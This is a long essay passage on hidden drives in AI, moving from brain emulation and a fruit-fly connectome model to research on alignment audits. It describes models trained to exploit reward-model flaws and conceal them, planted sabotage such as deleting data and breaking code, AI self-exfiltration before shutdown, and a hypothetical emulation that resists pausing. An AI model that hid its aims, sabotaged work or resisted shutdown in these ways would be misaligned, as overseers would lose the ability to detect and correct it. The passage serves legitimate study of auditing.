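None of these steps requires a theory of thought. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours. Similarly, someone can run an old video game on a new computer by reproducing what the old processor did with each instruction, without knowing the game's rules. They give the example of a theory that rhythms across the brain bind separate sensations into one perception. If that theory is right, a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythms even if its builders had never heard of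 them, and it would reproduce a grudge held by the person scanned in the same way.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* acknowledges that builders need some understanding of the brain to decide which data matter and to tell whether the result works. The plan also assumes that details below some level can be ignored. Engineers can predict a laser beam without following each atom, because the atoms and the beam operate on very different scales. In turbulent water, the small swirls keep changing the large ones, so a prediction can't leave them out. Nobody has shown which case the brain resembles. The consensus at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap was that the right level lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell.

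The level of detail at which a brain is copied could affect what happens to its drives. Memories probably depend largely on the pattern and strength of connections, while mood and appetite also depend heavily on chemicals that spread between cells or arrive in the blood. A copy made at the level of spikes might therefore remember everything the person knew and still want different things. The copy might also stay hungry however much it ate if its simulated body didn't release the gut hormones that help signal to the brain when to stop eating.

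### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume, he estimates. At birth it contains almost no useful knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is largely specified by the genes. It sends the learning part pain, hunger, pleasure and other signals of how things are going. When a toddler touches a hot stove, the steering part produces the pain, and the learning part learns to recognize stoves and avoid them. In reinforcement learning, the engineer who writes the reward function has a role similar to that of the steering part.

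Hunger has the clearest location of the drives that people would most like to find. Some neurons in the hypothalamus become active when the body is short of energy, and when researchers switch them on in a mouse that has just eaten, it eats again. Fear is more spread out. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain, learns which things are dangerous (Byrnes counts it mostly as part of the learning system). A woman known as S.M., who lost both amygdalae to a rare disease, showed no fear of snakes, spiders or haunted houses. But she panicked when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, so some other part of her brain could still produce terror.

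Attachment depends partly on two hormones, oxytocin and vasopressin, which act on reward circuits. Much of the evidence comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. The drive for status is the hardest to locate. It requires knowing who outranks whom, which the learning part has to work out, and caring about it, which presumably begins with something inborn. Nobody has found a status centre that could be removed from a brain or from a system copied from one.

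Experiments on animals suggest that copying only the learning part of the brain, in the hope of getting human intelligence without human rage, would go badly. Mice that cannot make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in motivation and movement, starve beside their food unless treated. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage near the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but could no longer run their lives. One spent almost half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment. The damage was in the cortex, but it seemed to have cut his reasoning off from the feelings that normally end a deliberation.

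A copied adult cortex without the steering part would still have decades of habits, but it would have no sound basis for learning new ones. Removing the whole steering part to make a copy safe could also remove the person's reasons for being decent, because affection and guilt probably depend on the same inborn signals as rage.

The same thing could happen by accident. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) says that electron microscopy shows which neurons connect but very little about the molecules that determine how they respond. Brains use hundreds of chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, but researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them, and most models leave them out. An early emulation would therefore probably reproduce the steering part of the brain least accurately.

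In a blog post, Watts (2012), *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*, the novelist and biologist Peter Watts doubted that an ordinary AI would fight to stay alive, because it "doesn't have a limbic system", the old name for the brain structures that handle emotion. He made an exception for brain emulation. A good enough model of a brain would behave like the original, he wrote, "and now you're talking about an AI with wants and needs".

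His readers disputed the first half of his argument. Thomas Hardman replied that a machine could decide to remove humans just to make itself more efficient, with no anger involved: "It's just bookkeeping." This is Omohundro's argument, and it is a fair reply, since the agent that hoarded keys had no limbic system either. But it doesn't refute the second half of Watts's argument. A copied person would fear death whether or not the fear was useful, while a planning machine would protect itself only when that served some goal, and might stop once the goal was met.

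### The fly that feeds without being hungry

The best test so far of what wiring alone can carry comes from a fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presented the connectome of the whole brain of a seven-day-old female fly in 2024. The later version of the map described in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* contains 139,255 neurons.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a slightly earlier version into a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Every neuron in it obeys the same simple rule. Its voltage, v, leaks back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts, while incoming signals, g, push it up or down and then fade:

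dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When an upstream neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells. It rises if the upstream neuron's transmitter is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire, so most firing depends on signals accumulating over time. The researchers were free to choose only the 0.275 figure. They took the other numbers from the map, predictions of each neuron's transmitter and earlier work, and they did not train the model.

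They then switched on the sugar-sensing neurons and monitored MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to eat. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The feeding response therefore came from the fly's particular wiring, and nobody had programmed it. Stimulating the sugar neurons on one side also activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits how real flies bend the proboscis towards food.

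Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91% were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's predictive ability. To test 106 of the predictions, the researchers used light to activate one type of neuron at a time and recorded whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right 95% of the time, but because only 14 types caused extension, always predicting no extension would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right on 84% of the remaining predictions.

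One correct prediction was more impressive than the percentages because it went against earlier work. That work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt among other things, attract flies. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though too weakly to overcome strong sugar. The researchers confirmed both effects by activating the neurons in living flies.

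The model's failures are informative about drives. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so a neuron that works by quieting an active neighbour has nothing to quiet. The model also leaves out the fly's internal state and the slower chemical signals called neuropeptides. It failed to predict the importance of a cell type named Usnea, which seems to need neuropeptides to affect feeding in real flies.

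The model has a feeding response but no hunger. It does not represent the difference between a starving fly and one that has just eaten. In a real fly, hunger mainly adjusts the neurons that taste sugar and some of the cells they connect to. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* describes how the circuit combines taste with this internal state. Someone could add a crude hunger setting to the model by making the sugar neurons more sensitive, but the model would only respond more strongly to sugar it was given. It would not search for food, as a hungry fly does.

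The experiment supports the second premise, but only for a reflex, which the builders copied without specifying it. It also complicates the first premise, because builders who don't understand a copied brain could still find it unusually easy to experiment on. The researchers could silence each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn and rerun the same moment, which nobody can do with a living animal.

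### How close anyone is

By Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, the fly model is still some way from an emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues also rate models on several scales. The fly model does well on connections and number of neurons, but it is at the bottom of the scales for synaptic change and chemical modulation because it has neither.

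| Animal | How much researchers have mapped at the level of synapses | What models do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete nervous systems | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains, and one male's whole central nervous system | Predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brains scanned, with checking still under way | Reproduce some eye movements and swimming responses |
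| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Detailed pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Feasibility tests on supercomputers |

Cost is one obstacle to mapping a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first roundworm project and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping a mouse brain is closer to affordable. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image one and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Better software has since cut the correction cost sharply, at least for small volumes.

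Recording neurons' activity is harder than mapping them. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will prevent such recordings in large brains for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to maps of mammalian brains. If a trained neural network made those predictions, both the emulated person's brain and the network that estimated its missing settings would be opaque.

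Few people expect an emulation of a human brain soon. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* puts it a few decades away, and the Oxford philosopher Saad (2025) thinks it may not be feasible for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal.

Some researchers who build these systems work at companies, whose announcements need careful reading. The fly paper lists Eon Systems, a San Francisco firm, as one author's present address. If a company shows a video of a simulated fly that walks up to food and eats, the walking may come from a controller that engineers wrote for the body, which the brain model only triggers. Shuffling the model's connections would show how much the wiring contributes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the stricter test of teaching an animal something before the scan and checking whether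 the copy remembers it.

### Copies, inventions and which comes first

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks a system based on a human being would probably keep the basic values of its source. Those values are imperfect, but people understand their imperfections well. Designers of a system produced by learning or evolution can influence the result only through the starting point, the procedure and what they reward. He finds evolved systems especially worrying because there is little reason to expect systems selected for reproducing successfully to defer to another species. He therefore thinks the human-based approach has much to recommend it, at least from the standpoint of human self-interest.

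Robin Hanson, who has written most about what a society of emulations would be like, also expects them to work, gossip, compete and mostly obey the law, as people do. But he expects employers to make enormous numbers of copies of a few unusually productive people. Human nature in general would then be a poor guide to how the population behaves, and the quirks of those few would matter a great deal. For example, if one of them had an unnoticed weakness for flattery, all of that person's copies would have it too.

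Nick Bostrom's main fear is that people will never get as far as a faithful copy, because brain research might first teach engineers enough to build a powerful machine that works partly like a brain and has no particular person's values. In terms of Byrnes's division, this could happen if a company worked out how the cortex learns before anyone understood how the hypothalamus makes people care about one another. The company would then have a very capable learner but would have to invent the reward itself, and would face the same problem as in the example of the coin at the end of the level.

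How likely this is depends on what emulation research reveals along the way. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations could reveal dangerous algorithms, but concedes that they may be harder to exploit than this argument assumes. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded the work need not help AI research very much, since copying a brain doesn't depend on understanding its algorithms. Carboncopies promotes emulation research, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The fly model offers some support for both sides, because the researchers built it without knowing how the fly's brain computes and then used it to find out how parts of that brain compute.

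Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also think the order of discoveries matters. They tentatively conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also make a weaker prediction that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. This implies that understanding an opaque system better before building it could make the outcome worse.

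Much of the danger they describe depends on whether people can protect the computers that run emulations, not on what the emulations want. They expect emulation to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily steal computing time. A thief who stole a copy of a person could also keep altering her drives until she cooperated.

Even well-behaved emulations may be only a step towards other kinds of AI. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, doubts that a world of emulations would be stable but thinks it might help people build safe AI, by having trustworthy human minds work quickly when it matters most. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo written after the 2025 report, asks whether this is realistic. Human emulation is probably decades away, and other kinds of AI seem likely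 to arrive first.

### A kind person at a thousand times the speed

Suppose a patient and generous schoolteacher called Ruth agrees to a scan, and the copy is perfect. It runs a thousand times faster than she did, which is about the speed Hanson expects of a typical emulation. It can also create, pause and delete further copies of Ruth, who do the work.

One day in the outside world is now about two years and nine months for her. If her supervisor leaves at five and returns at nine the next morning, she has been on her own for 22 months. When she asks him a question and he thinks for five seconds, she waits 83 minutes. Even if she isn't ambitious, she will soon stop asking.

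Most of what drives the system was already present in the woman who was scanned. She liked to be right, wanted people to think well of her, disliked being contradicted and was afraid of dying. These drives did little harm because ordinary life restrained her. She needed her colleagues' goodwill. She got tired, and her bad moods had usually passed before she could act on them. She learned to listen to people who argued with her because she could not switch them off.

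Nobody, including Ruth, can say how much of her kindness depended on this. She may have been kind because she cared about people, or because being unkind would have made her lose friends and sleep. Both explanations fit everything she did as a teacher, just as "reach the coin" and "go right" both fit the training levels. She could be sincere about her motives and still be wrong, as Morbius was.

Some of Ruth's aims would look new but come from drives she already had. She might start to guard the electricity supply, or object to maintenance that required pausing her. Chalmers gives a similar example, in which an ordinary wish for self-preservation might lead emulations to value emulations more than people with biological brains do. Someone who had listed Ruth's drives before the scan could have predicted such aims, even if the list did not mention protecting power stations.

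Her choices about which copies to duplicate and which to retire could produce a tendency that is new in a stronger sense. The copies start out identical and drift apart as they have different experiences. Suppose she makes new copies of those who get on with the work and retires those who raise objections. After enough rounds of this selective breeding, she would have a staff that rarely objected to anything, even if she never did anything she would call cruel. Neither she nor the scientists who scanned her would have specified that tendency, and she might think morale had improved.

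Hanson would point out that this story leaves out most of the institutions that keep powerful people in line. He thinks it matters more that such systems obey the law than that they share our values, and a society of emulations could have its own courts, rivals and contracts. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws if its values differed enough from theirs. Both points apply to Ruth. If she lived among equals who ran at her speed and could refuse her, her life would be something like the one she was used to, and her past behaviour would be a much better guide to how she would act.

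### Models trained on brain recordings

There is also a halfway case. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 survey by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, discusses training ordinary neural networks on recordings of brain activity, so that they come to process information more as people do. The usual method adds a second term to the training objective:

total penalty = error on the task + λ × mismatch with the brain recordings

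where λ sets how much the match counts. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues used a version of this with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. If the mouse's neurons responded similarly to two pictures, the network paid a penalty for treating them very differently. The resulting image classifiers coped better with noisy pictures and with pictures altered to fool them. Later, Omer Moussa and colleagues adjusted speech models to predict brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models improved at some tasks that depend on meaning.

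These results concern perception and language and are not evidence that a model has picked up a drive. In principle a model could, much as language models pick up personas from text. A volunteer in a scanner may be bored, uncomfortable or hungry, and the recording includes whatever traces those states leave. Training penalises mismatches with these traces in the same way as mismatches with the traces of understanding a sentence. The network would still be closer to the diary model than to an emulation, because a recording captures far less than the brain's full state. It might reproduce the signs of hunger without having anything that steers it towards food.

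Mineault and colleagues also consider using such data more ambitiously, to infer the goals that guide the brain's learning. If this worked for the steering part, engineers could identify a human drive and decide whether to include it. For now, most recordings come from elsewhere in the brain. The largest ones in mice cover the cortex, near the surface where microscopes can reach, while the hypothalamus lies at the bottom of the brain.

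## What an audit can and cannot establish

The third premise of the worry is that the builders' tests can miss a hidden drive. For language models, the main safeguard against this is the alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has aims its developers did not want. Any audit can miss something, and researchers have tried to find out how often this happens by planting an aim in a model and asking people who don't know about it to find it.

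### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, which Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have. One was that they give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three kinds of training:

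- They trained it on AI-written documents that presented all 52 flaws as fact.
- They trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and left the other five out.
- They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. Without this training, it readily said that it wanted a high score.

The researchers left five reward-model flaws out of training to check what the model had learned. If it had only picked up 47 separate habits, it would have had no reason to exploit the other five. But it exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, in tests that covered those five and new flaws introduced only at that point. The only link between these behaviours was that the model had been told reward models rate them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models. Moving the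 coin in CoinRun separated possible aims in a similar way.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. Their access to the model varied, and three teams could also search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to say that the model was exploiting flaws in reward models, and list all 52.

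The three teams with the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. The teams' tactics included cataloguing the model's quirks and asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also began its answer for it with a secret note about what not to mention, which the model sometimes continued with a statement that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. But the decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the flaws. A team could then read the list there, or ask the model for everything it could tell them about the subject.

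The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features people can name, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", and looked through the features that became active. One of them led to the documents about reward models. Typing the same sentence into an ordinary search for training documents with a similar meaning worked just as well, so finding the documents did not require examining the model's internal activity.

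The autoencoder did better when an auditor started from an odd behaviour, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for chocolate omelettes turned up only recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were about flaws in reward models, and the researchers switched these features on and off to show that they were one cause of the model adding chocolate.

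Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams, and notes that a real model's faults may not come from a small set of documents. The second point is a serious limitation when an audit is looking for hidden drives. For example, no document could have explained why the coin agent moved to the right.

### The open replication

Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same documents, then trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited more flaws. It too exploited flaws they had held out of training. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers was worse at exploiting the held-out flaws, so the same bad habits can reflect a general aim to different degrees.

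The replica was also harder to question. After training it not to reveal its aim, the researchers had an automated interrogator try 100 times to make it mention the flaws. The replica almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Two tricks that had occasionally worked on the original model also failed on the replica. When Marks's team made the original write the user's side of the conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the flaws, and when they had it complete a description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4% did.

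A sparse autoencoder found a feature that was active when the replica added a country's population for no reason, used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. The feature was also active on the documents about reward models. But in the original Llama it had responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its usual meaning would not have made an auditor suspicious. The researchers already knew the answer when they found the feature. They did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team starting from nothing.

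### Which tools help

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5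 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that made the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the beginnings of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
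| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from an automated tester that had already questioned the model | 30.9% |
| A way of steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked from outside the model, by getting it to produce a wide variety of text. The helper made a large difference because the agent used the techniques badly on its own. For instance, in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it.

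Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. The tools raised average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent then followed false leads. A confession is therefore weak evidence, at least when an auditor has pushed the model into it.

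Some failures came from how the agent interpreted the evidence. One model wrote programs that passed tests without solving the underlying problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't work out what the model was doing.

How a model had acquired its behaviour affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group most resembles future models. Every model in the collection also has a planted behaviour, and the agents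 knew there was something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

### Testing a company's own procedure

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

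Bowman classified all five models correctly, three as saboteurs and two as harmless. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, including statements of their intention to do harm, but averaging thousands of results obscured it. Bowman found this evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

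This is reassuring about crude sabotage, but five models are too few to give a useful error rate. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20, and one that wrongly flags 77% of harmless models would clear both harmless ones about as often. The researchers had also not trained the saboteurs to hide, and all three sometimes did blatant damage. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model whose sabotage always looked like an honest mistake would be much harder to catch.

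### Are planted aims too easy to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that researchers planted the aims recently, with a narrow set of examples, in models that were otherwise finished. A drive that developed gradually during ordinary training, mixed in with everything else the model learned, might not leave the obvious traces that Minder and colleagues found after narrow training. *How to train your model organism*, a paper from October 2026, argues that a realistic test model should also keep its general abilities and show no obvious unnatural signs in its text or internal activity. According to this paper, the report on the original auditing game measured only how often the model showed the planted behaviour.

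In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by planting the same quirk in several ways. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 small models with seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into data from the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards.

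They then used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In the models they had trained directly, the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time for the most realistic training method. They also trained 96 models on the output of others that had a quirk, and for these the average was 16.3%. So two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. Mixing in unrelated training data, which people had expected to hide a quirk, sometimes made it easier to find and sometimes harder.

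These results support the objection, though the models had only about a billion weights and the quirks were still planted. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect. Their best results also mostly depended on comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk, and such a version may not exist for a drive that arose during original training.

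In another respect, planted aims may be harder to find than natural ones. The auditing game, its replication and AuditBench all trained their models not to confess. A tendency that arose by accident usually has no such protection, and an auditor might find it just by talking to the model for long enough. Tests with planted aims could therefore overestimate how well auditors can read a model's internals and underestimate how much they can learn from its behaviour.

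### Behaviours nobody planted

The best answer to the objection is to test the tools on behaviour that arose by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), with thousands of oddities in models' answers to real users' requests. For example, when Google's Gemma explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The real range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". It had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

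In a counterfactual experiment, the investigator changes one thing in the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. This doesn't require looking inside the network, and fully investigating one behaviour costs about one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of such experiments to test three tools that read a model's activity: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a network that describes activity in ordinary language. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour.

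None of the tools improved the model's predictions, and models from two other companies also did no better with the tools than without them. The tools usually showed the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that one caused the other. The language-describing tool's output included this causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easier to detect because they look out of place. If the idea of reward models is active inside a model while it writes a recipe, an auditor can see that the idea didn't come from the recipe. The cause of Gemma's mistake about the code, by contrast, was in the prompt. A lasting drive might be more like the planted quirks, since it would be active in many unrelated conversations. The negative result is therefore strong evidence about the causes of particular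 mistakes but weaker evidence about drives. It also applies only to tools that observe a model without changing it, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, had more success with natural behaviours by using training itself as the test. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small fraction of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch. They measure this as

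recovered share = (behaviour after training a fraction of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them)

In one case, Kane and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. It did not do this on their test prompts, and earlier researchers had needed a large evolutionary search to find prompts that triggered it. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. In a similar test, Gemma learned to express distress, which it already tends to do in long conversations, more easily than it learned to answer English questions in Greek.

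An auditor using this method doesn't have to know what triggers a behaviour, but must suspect the behaviour and supply examples of it. The method therefore can't find a drive nobody has thought of. Kane and colleagues also say they have not established how often the method misses a real tendency or reports a false one.

### What companies report about their own models

Companies now publish their audit results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers topics including reward hacking and the ability to carry out sabotage. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the company ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One AI system questioned the model, and another scored it on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

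The verdicts are mostly favourable. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that Anthropic, in its April 2026 card, called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" released model and described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic's finding in one of its risk reports was "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". When it audited its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it found none that was egregiously misaligned, but saw concerning behaviour from all of them in simulations.

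Audits have found some tendencies that nobody planted. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the automated tester Anthropic developed for Claude 4 found what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long, open-ended conversations drift towards gratitude and mysticism. The tester also found seven of ten planted behaviours. Conversations reach the "spiritual bliss" state from different starting points, which is one sign of a drive. Further tests would be needed to show whether the model finds another way there if the usual one is blocked. Internal tests also revealed the overstepping that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

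Audits can find unplanned tendencies before a model's release, including some serious enough to stop the release. None of the published audits described here found a coherent, long-term aim of the kind Carlsmith calls scheming. This could mean that the models had no such aim, or that the audits would have missed it.

### What a clean result is worth

A clean result is more reassuring when the audit catches a larger share of hidden drives. The table extends the earlier invented example, with a 10% prior chance of a drive and a 5% false alarm rate, to audits that catch different shares of drives. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a drive, and 855 of the other 900 get a clean result.

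| Share of drives the audit catches | Models with a drive that get a clean result | Chance that a model with a clean result has a drive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 5 / 860 = 0.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 40 / 895 = 4.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 / 945 = 9.5% |

A clean result from the best audit cuts the chance of a hidden drive to about a seventeenth of what it was, while a clean result from the worst changes it almost not at all. Success rates in AuditBench vary nearly as widely. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group of models, and at that rate a clean result would leave a 1.5% chance of a drive. At the average rate for the hardest group, 22.2%, it would leave an 8.3% chance.

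A second audit helps only if it can catch hidden drives that the first one missed. If each audit catches 60% of hidden drives and their errors are independent, a second clean result lowers the chance that the system has one from about 4.5% to about 1.9%. If the second audit repeats the same scenarios and overlooks the same drives, the chance stays close to 4.5%, however many more conversations the auditors read.

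### Why nobody knows the catch rate

Researchers can calculate an audit's catch rate only if they know how many drives there were to catch. They know this for drives they planted themselves. For natural drives, they can count only the ones that somebody has found, so the count leaves out any that every audit missed.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) puts this problem into a formula. If C is the number of good cases, U the number of failures nobody has noticed, and p the share of those failures that an audit catches, then

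apparent alignment = C / (C + pU)

true alignment = C / (C + U)

If there are 90 good cases and ten unnoticed failures, and an audit catches six of the failures, alignment appears to be 90/96, or about 94%, when it is really 90%. Someone who knew that the audit catches 60% of failures could divide six by 0.6 to get ten and correct the figure. Without that rate, they could conclude only that true alignment is below 94%.

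Comparing two independent audits can give an estimate of how many tendencies both missed, much as ecologists compare two searches to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If one audit found 20 unplanned tendencies in a model, another found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the audits would have found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. But this assumes that the audits are independent and that every tendency is equally easy to find. If some tendencies are hard for every method to find, the real total would be higher, and the tendencies missed would be the kind that matter most here.

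More testing of the same kind reduces uncertainty about some risks. If a model had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing something harmful in each session, 2,300 sessions would have about a 90% chance of showing it at least once. But if the model did it only in a situation missing from the test scenarios, no number of sessions would show it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

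A clean score can come from a lack of ability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a model would copy itself out of its developer's control before a shutdown. Several models scored zero, but they never considered copying themselves because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A more capable model with the same tendencies might notice, so their score is weak evidence of how their successors would behave.

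The catch rate can also fall over time. If developers retrain a model until it passes an audit, the version they release may still have the unwanted tendency in a form the audit doesn't detect, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* shows that if audits get worse at detecting failures as systems grow, audited alignment can stay about the same while true alignment falls towards zero. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping some tests out of retraining, using them only once on the finished model, and writing new ones for the next model.

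## Oversight when understanding is incomplete

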